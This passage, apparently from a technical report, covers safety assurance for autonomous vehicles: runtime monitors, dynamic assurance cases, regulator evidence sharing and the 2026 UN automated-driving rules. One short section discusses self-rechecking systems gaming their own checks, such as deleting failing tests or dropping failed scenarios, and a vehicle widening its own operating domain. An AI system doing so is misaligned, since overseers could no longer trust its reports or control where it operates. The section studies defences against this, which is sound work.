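Abeywickrama and colleagues implemented only the design phase. They added labels to the generated argument by hand, including estimates of the cost of renewing evidence. They have not yet built the monitors that would reopen a goal when an assumption fails, or the software that would use the labels to plan updates. The study also includes no learned component. It shows that a document can be updated automatically, but not that a working robot can be assured continuously.

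### From a requirement to a running check

The monitors themselves are further advanced. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how NASA set out to turn written requirements into checks for ICAROUS, its software for autonomous drones. The example requirement is that a drone must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft.

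1. An engineer enters the rule in FRET as a condition that must always hold in flight: `horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50`, where the bar means "or".
2. FRET produces a formula that refers only to the present and past, so software can evaluate it during the flight.
3. A tool called Ogma translates the formula into Copilot, a language for runtime monitors, and writes the code that connects the monitor to the drone's data.
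4. Copilot generates a C program that uses a fixed amount of memory. At each step, this program reads the latest distances and calls a function, called a handler, if the rule is broken.
5. The handler alerts the operator, who can return the drone to a safe state.

This monitor raises the alarm only once the drone is too close. If two aircraft approach each other at 100 feet per second and the operator needs five seconds to react, the alert has to come at 250 + 5 × 100 = 750 feet. Engineers therefore need a separate warning rule with a larger distance.

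Errors can also enter when Copilot generates the C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C program calls the same handlers with the same values as the Copilot version. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof verifies the translation but does not validate the rule, so it would not catch a limit mistakenly written as 25 feet instead of 250.

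R2U2, another monitoring tool, can also use requirements from FRET. Agogino and colleagues explain that it can run in software or on a programmable chip, typically updates every tenth of a second or every second, and can return "maybe" when a rule depends on what happens next. It can check a network's outputs as well as the surroundings. One of their example rules allows the taxiing system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. But this system's network performs badly after about 2 p.m., so the monitor could report no violation during half an hour of poor performance.

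In a runtime assurance design, the system hands control from the learned component to a simpler, trusted fallback when a monitor detects a violation. Switching at the first bad reading could cause many false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly reports a violation once in a thousand checks will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, requiring three bad readings in a row reduces this to about one every three years, but it delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels four metres. Dirt on a lens would affect all three readings, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

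The fallback has to suit the fault. An alert may be enough for a slow robot with an attentive operator, while a car with a blocked camera may need to brake at once. Agogino and colleagues give the example of switching to a second network when something blocks a sensitive part of the camera image. The team should also record the violation against the claim it affects. Otherwise the assurance case may still rest on the assumption that the fallback isn't needed, even if the system uses it every day.

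### Leaving the ODD and losing touch with the world

Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system outside its operating conditions from one whose model no longer describes those conditions correctly. If a car approved for clear weather enters fog, it has left its ODD. It should slow down, stop or hand over control, but its clear-weather evidence remains valid and will apply again when the fog lifts.

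Worn brakes can cause the second problem on a clear, dry day. By the braking formula given earlier, a planner that assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² orders full braking 17.4 metres from the pedestrian when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the brakes now achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 21.6 metres to keep the ten-foot gap. In the worst case it hits the pedestrian, even though every condition listed in the ODD holds. The proof about the planner is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to this car.

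Engineers can detect this fault by comparing expected and measured deceleration each time the car brakes. They have to choose such comparisons in advance, which is harder for assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as how pedestrians behave near electric scooters. Leahy and colleagues note that ordinary runtime monitors and detectors of unusual inputs are not designed to detect when a model has stopped matching reality, and they call for methods that are.

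### Confidence that changes during operation

A dynamic assurance case uses operating data to update confidence in its claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking claims to safety performance indicators (measurements with alert limits) and giving each piece of evidence a date and version. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest a confidence score for each goal, with a minimum such as 0.95. If the score falls below the minimum, the software reopens the goal for review.

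A Bayesian calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that a radar meets its specification. A monitor raises an alarm in 1 percent of operating hours if the radar does meet it, and in 20 percent if it does not. After an hour with an alarm, the assessor's confidence falls to

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.49

and the goal reopens. After ten hours without an alarm, confidence instead rises to 99.4 percent.

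This increase is justified only if the monitor can detect the fault. If the same fault disables both the radar and the monitor, hours without an alarm provide no information, and confidence should stay at 95 percent or lower. The calculation also treats the ten hours as independent, although they may all come from the same empty road. Confidence in a dynamic case can therefore rise because nothing has tested the claim. It is safer to let alarms reopen claims automatically but require a person to review new evidence before confidence can rise.

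### Who verifies the rechecking

Leahy and colleagues consider a system that verifies itself again after a change, for example by running new simulations. They acknowledge that somebody then has to verify the program that does the rechecking. If a second program checks the first, the second also has to be verified.

A small, fixed checker can limit this problem. The vehicle could use complicated software to search for a new proof and a much simpler program to check the result, as with Marabou's certificates. Engineers would have to verify the checker thoroughly, but they would repeat that work only if the checker changed. CopilotVerifier similarly checks each generated monitor instead of the whole compiler, although its users must still trust the software that models the C program and the solvers that complete the proofs.

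A checker cannot establish that the vehicle's model of the world is right. If a car's brakes have worn but its new simulations still use the old braking figure, the car could pass them all, however many it runs. The recheck needs measurements that do not depend on the assumption in doubt, such as a braking test at a service centre.

The system must also not be able to make its own recheck easier. In Assay, programs cannot approve their own claims, and the tool rejects a change if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved it. Assay blocked all nine forms of cheating that Tiwari and colleagues tried, including deleting a failing test, but they had designed both the cheating and the defences. A car that checks itself needs similar protection against dropping the test scenarios it fails.

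Developers can reasonably let a vehicle narrow its own operational design domain (ODD), for example by ruling out night driving after it fails to detect several pedestrians. If the recheck is wrong, the usual result is a cancelled journey, although an unnecessary stop on a motorway could be dangerous. Wrongly widening the ODD would put the vehicle in conditions it cannot handle. The developer, rather than the vehicle, should therefore decide whether to widen it, using evidence that does not come from the vehicle alone.

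## Sharing evidence among developers, suppliers, regulators and the public

Regulators who approve a self-driving car, insurers who cover it and pedestrians who cross in front of it all rely on evidence that engineers produced inside a few companies. Most of them could not reproduce that evidence. Sending everyone the complete assurance case would not solve this problem. SMIRK's case for a single detector included 34 documents, datasets and other items, and a commercial developer would want to keep many such items secret.

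### What each party has to decide

| Party | Decision | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether the model is ready to hand over | Required accuracy, speed and operating conditions |
| Supplier | What to promise about the part | How the integrator will mount and use it |
| System integrator | Whether the part suits the vehicle | Its guarantees, assumptions, version and known failures |
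| Regulator | Whether to allow the vehicle on the road, and when to withdraw it | The whole safety argument, the results behind it, incidents in service |
| Insurer | What to charge, and who pays after a crash | Crashes per kilometre, software version, whether a person was driving |
| Operator | Where and when to run the vehicles today | Limits of the ODD, current faults, what to do after an emergency stop |
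| User | Whether to get in, and when to take over | Whether the system is driving, and what the user must still do |
| Bystander | Whether to step out in front of the vehicle | Whether it will stop |

One company can fill several of these roles. A robotaxi firm, for example, can train its own models and run its own cars. Regulation can also be divided. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* separates type approval, which checks a vehicle against technical standards, from authorisation for self-driving, and a further regulator oversees vehicles in use.

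Bystanders get the least information. Japan has proposed an exterior lamp on automated vehicles to show when software is driving, though it would not show whether the car has detected a person about to cross. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70 percent of respondents wanted some visible distinction between automated and human driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026), a web page that summarises UN working papers on vehicle rules.

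### Different views of the same evidence

A developer can serve all these readers from one store of evidence, provided that every published statement follows from a claim in the store. Suppose the store contains a contract A ⇒ G for a planner, where A is "the car is travelling at up to 70 km/h" and G is "the planner orders full braking within 0.1 seconds of a pedestrian alert". A simpler statement A′ ⇒ G′ follows from it if

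A′ ⇒ A and G ⇒ G′

The writer may narrow the conditions or weaken the guarantee. For example, a leaflet for city drivers could correctly state that the planner commands full braking within a second at speeds up to 50 km/h. It could not leave out the 50 km/h limit, because the engineers have no evidence for higher speeds.

Averages need more care, because they may not hold under narrower conditions. If a detector misses 7 percent of pedestrians overall, and one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the detector could miss every wheelchair user and only about 6 percent of everyone else. An organisation for disabled people needs the figure for wheelchair users, which nobody can work out from the overall rate.

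A correct statement can also mislead. A newspaper reader could easily take ScenicProver's bound of 94.59 percent to mean that the emergency-braking car hits something in 5 percent of cases, but an inaccurate distance estimate also counted as a failure. A public version should explain what counted as a failure and name the software version.

Developers also need to receive information. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect an autonomous system to behave "reasonably", and that somebody has to turn the ethical, legal and social expectations of users, bystanders and regulators into specifications that engineers can check. The UK government has begun by asking the public, inviting people without technical expertise to respond to the consultation for its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*.

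### Agreeing on requirements with MLTE

Misunderstandings also arise inside a single project. Data scientists may deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the product, because nobody told them how fast it had to be. Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues give this example in *MLTEing Models* to explain why they developed MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation). MLTE combines a process for meetings and tests with a Python library that records the results.

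1. Model developers and their customers agree on accuracy goals and how to measure them.
2. The developers test the model on its own, compare it with a baseline, and improve it until it is ready for the next step.
3. Developers, system owners and other stakeholders meet again and write a specification. It lists the properties that the model needs in the finished system, under the headings of functionality, robustness and costs.
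4. The developers measure each property. A small function called a validator compares each result with an acceptable range.
5. The library combines the specification and the validated results in a report.

For a pedestrian detector, participants in the second meeting could add a processing time limit of 50 milliseconds per image on the car's own computer. The library can store results from other machine-learning tools, so the developers do not have to change how they test.

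The specification in the printed example names two properties, performance on the task and the computing resources used in training, but sets no limit for either, which is a weakness in negotiation. The accuracy limit, 0.85, appears only in the code that produces the report, after the developers have measured accuracy, so a developer who had measured 0.86 could then choose 0.85 as the limit. The report also includes no evidence about the resources used in training. Maffey and colleagues probably shortened the example for print, but a team that uses MLTE should agree on the limits and record them at the second meeting.

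When Maffey and colleagues published the paper, practitioners had not yet evaluated the MLTE process or library. The team planned to interview organisations about how they evaluate models and how MLTE would fit in. Such interviews can show whether people would be willing to use MLTE, but finding out whether it prevents surprises at integration would require comparing projects that use it with similar projects that do not.

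### When a supplier wants to keep its evidence secret

MLTE is easiest to use when everyone can see the same results, but an outside supplier may not allow that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, points out that a safety case reveals design choices, test methods and engineering reasoning that competitors would like to have. It adds that carmakers often know little about their suppliers' own suppliers, some of which are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. It also notes that American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, so a frank safety analysis could be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. A company that fears this may record fewer of its doubts, which would make its assurance case less useful to everybody.

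| Arrangement | What the integrator receives | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The model, data and test records | Whether the records are complete, and whether the integrator has the time and skill to examine them |
| Signed claims | Statements about a named version, with the supplier's digital signature | Whether the statements are true, and whether the supplier's tests resemble the integrator's use |
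| Independent audit | The conclusion of an auditor who has seen the secret records | The auditor's competence and thoroughness, and any change since the audit |

Companies reveal the least when they share signed claims, which they can exchange through ETB2. Signing also makes it hard for a supplier to deny later what it promised.

An integrator can check some claims about a part without seeing inside it. Suppose a supplier claims that its detector misses 7 percent of pedestrians. The integrator tests the detector on images of 1,000 different pedestrians, sampled from the conditions in which the car will drive, and rejects it if it misses more than 83. A detector that misses 7 percent would fail this test about once in 20 attempts, while one that misses 10 percent would fail about 19 times in 20. The test works only if the supplier has not seen the images, so the integrator must keep them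 secret.

An audit can check things that such a test cannot, such as whether the supplier trained the detector on images from its own test set. As the Nimrod case showed, an auditor's approval also needs supporting evidence. A sensible arrangement combines signed claims for every version, an audit of the records behind the most important claims, and the integrator's own tests in the vehicle.

In October 2026, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined a more formal solution, in which authorities would approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do with lights and tyres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the benefits listed in their paper include independent audits and not having to repeat the same assessment for every car model. The paper also warns that the requirements are hard to split between supplier and carmaker, that companies might withhold information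 from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It therefore suggests that both companies meet the safety-management requirements and that validation still take place in the vehicle. Validation in the vehicle is essential because a system that brakes in time in a small car may brake too late in a loaded van.

### Two UN instruments and their dates

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. These systems perform the whole driving task while active, so the rules do not cover driver assistance.

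The European Union already had similar rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covered fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between two points, and in valet parking. It required a safety management system, documents showing that the vehicle was free of unreasonable risk, an assessment of simulation tools, and reports on vehicles in use. It defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

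The forum adopted the UN rules in two separate votes, under two international agreements with different members.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Recognition | Other parties accept a vehicle approved in one country | No mutual recognition |
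| Next step | Enters into force unless too many parties object | Each country decides how to put it into national law |
| Date | End of January 2027, if adopted | Established by the June vote, with no common date for national laws |

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from the vote, while a UN official told AFP, in The Korea Herald, that it would be January 2027. The United Nations' formal notice (2026) supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. The notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives the 62 parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day.

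Under the global technical regulation, by contrast, each country is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and to notify the forum if it cannot, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards have to be objective and specific. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments on it until July 2027.

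### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after deployment. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically. They can check, for example, that the company has a procedure for handling a report that its car failed to detect a wheelchair user, but only tests of the car can show whether it now detects wheelchair users.

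The second requirement is a safety case for the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must cover the ODD, the hazards and the manufacturer's response to them. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the January 2026 draft set no numerical performance limits. The draft did contain absolute statements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

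Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers have to show that their simulators are credible, meaning that they know the simulators' limits well enough to tell which results to rely on. Suppose a car needs half a metre more to stop on a wet track than in the simulator. If the car stops 30 centimetres from a pedestrian in a simulated wet-road test, the result doesn't show that the real car would stop in time, but a result with a gap of three metres may still be useful. The manufacturer has to make such comparisons separately for each use of the simulator.

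Track tests add dangerous encounters staged with dummies, and road tests add unplanned ones. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors verify that the "combined coverage" of all three kinds of test is enough to support the safety case. Other paragraphs require scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and an explanation of the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to judge coverage of the ODD.

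In the paragraphs Foretellix quotes from these provisions, coverage only has to be "reasonable", and the manufacturer proposes the metric and the target. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, nevertheless presents the provisions as a pass-or-fail criterion. As with the scheme of Chang and colleagues, a manufacturer could reach 100 percent coverage without running a single test that involves a wheelchair user. Assessors therefore have to examine the coverage scheme as well as the score.

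Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under the draft global regulation, each country could choose whether to do so, and the text did not define the test scenarios precisely. Keeping the scenarios secret would prevent a manufacturer from tuning the car to pass.

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer has to monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report these to the authorities and update its hazard analysis. A recorder in each vehicle stores data for investigators. Reports of these events can reveal errors in the safety case that testing missed, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

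The value of the reports depends on what manufacturers have to report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that a threshold based on "medical attention" could cover somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing just because a minor bump broke a sensor. It wants the thresholds to match those in existing US reporting rules, which NHTSA is renewing with lighter requirements. A higher threshold would save work but exclude minor collisions that may share a cause with serious ones.

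Counting only crashes has the same drawback, so the European Commission has studied indicators that could give earlier warning. It tested them on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the best indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead. It ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to help investigators choose which recordings to examine, but most alarms would probably be false because normal driving is vastly more common than crashes.

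### The dispute over fixed tests

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of that session.

This choice is reasonable because a parking system and a motorway truck need different tests, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Developers could also tune their software to a published list and neglect everything else. No affordable road test could establish a rate of fatal accidents. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards do not yet exist.

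The main objection to the global regulation is that it provides no way to tell when a manufacturer has done enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the regulation but argues that "competent and careful human driver" has no measurable baseline. It also complains that the draft does not specify how many scenarios would be sufficient, and that regulating a company's procedures does not guarantee a minimum level of safety.

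The choice of reference driver can determine whether a collision counts as avoidable. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 13.3 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes a second and a half to react needs 23.3 metres and hits the pedestrian. A manufacturer that uses the slower driver as its standard could therefore argue that its car need not avoid this collision either.

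Britain has proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the human standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) says the proposal allows different approaches, some based on a reference driver and others on behaviour. The authority would see which approach each manufacturer chose, but two manufacturers' results would not be comparable unless they chose the same reference driver.

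The carmakers' position is not entirely consistent, because they ask for objective criteria but would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is just as hard to measure. They also complain that the simulation requirements are too detailed, covering even the qualifications of individual employees. This does not contradict their complaint about vagueness, because a rule can specify the paperwork in detail without specifying how good the simulator has to be.

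Others would start with stricter rules. The law firm DAC Beachcroft recommends that Britain focus on safety at first and relax requirements once experience shows they are excessive. It argues that tightening the rules after accidents would damage public trust and raise costs for those who pay compensation. China is already adding more detailed provisions to national rules based on the UN text.

Fixed tests can complement safety cases. Failing a test can show that a car is unsafe, and an assessor can see the failure without access to secret documents. Because passing a short series of tests does not prove that a car is safe, a country could set such tests as a minimum and still require a safety case for everything they leave out.

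### Whether regulators can judge what they receive

A flexible rule depends on the people who apply it, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation states that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. The Alliance cites no survey or test of authorities, and its members would have to undergo the reviews it opposes. Still, several of the regulators' own documents suggest that they have much left to settle.

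A guidance document to help manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the rules consistently went to the forum in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

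Europe's experience was similar. The first guidance on its 2022 rules appeared at the beginning of 2024. About three years after the rules, a second addendum from the European Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025) provided guidance on the tests that approval authorities carry out themselves.

The assessment provisions also have gaps. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 without a matching assessment, and assessments without a matching requirement. In the same series, Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a model has no separate detector or planner for an assessor to examine, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan proposed to begin by identifying the main issues, so specific requirements are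 probably not coming soon.

Simulation evidence may be the hardest to assess. A workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN vehicle rules considered a proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it left open what qualifications authorities and their technical services need, how to define levels of credibility, and what safety margins to use. An authority that cannot judge a simulator has to trust the manufacturer's account of it or require more physical tests.

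Regulators have started to pool their experience in a series of workshops led by Canada, France and Japan. They first met on 15 October 2026 to discuss how to apply the two regulations. The workshops should make their interpretations more consistent, but they do not measure whether an authority would notice a serious fault in a safety case.

Under mutual recognition, an authority's ability to assess a safety case also matters to the countries that accept its approvals. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that only receive an approved vehicle, and Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A pedestrian in Zurich may therefore depend on a review carried out abroad that Swiss officials are not required to have the expertise to repeat. Before relying on each other's approvals, authorities could review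 the same safety case with faults planted in it and publish how many each of them found.
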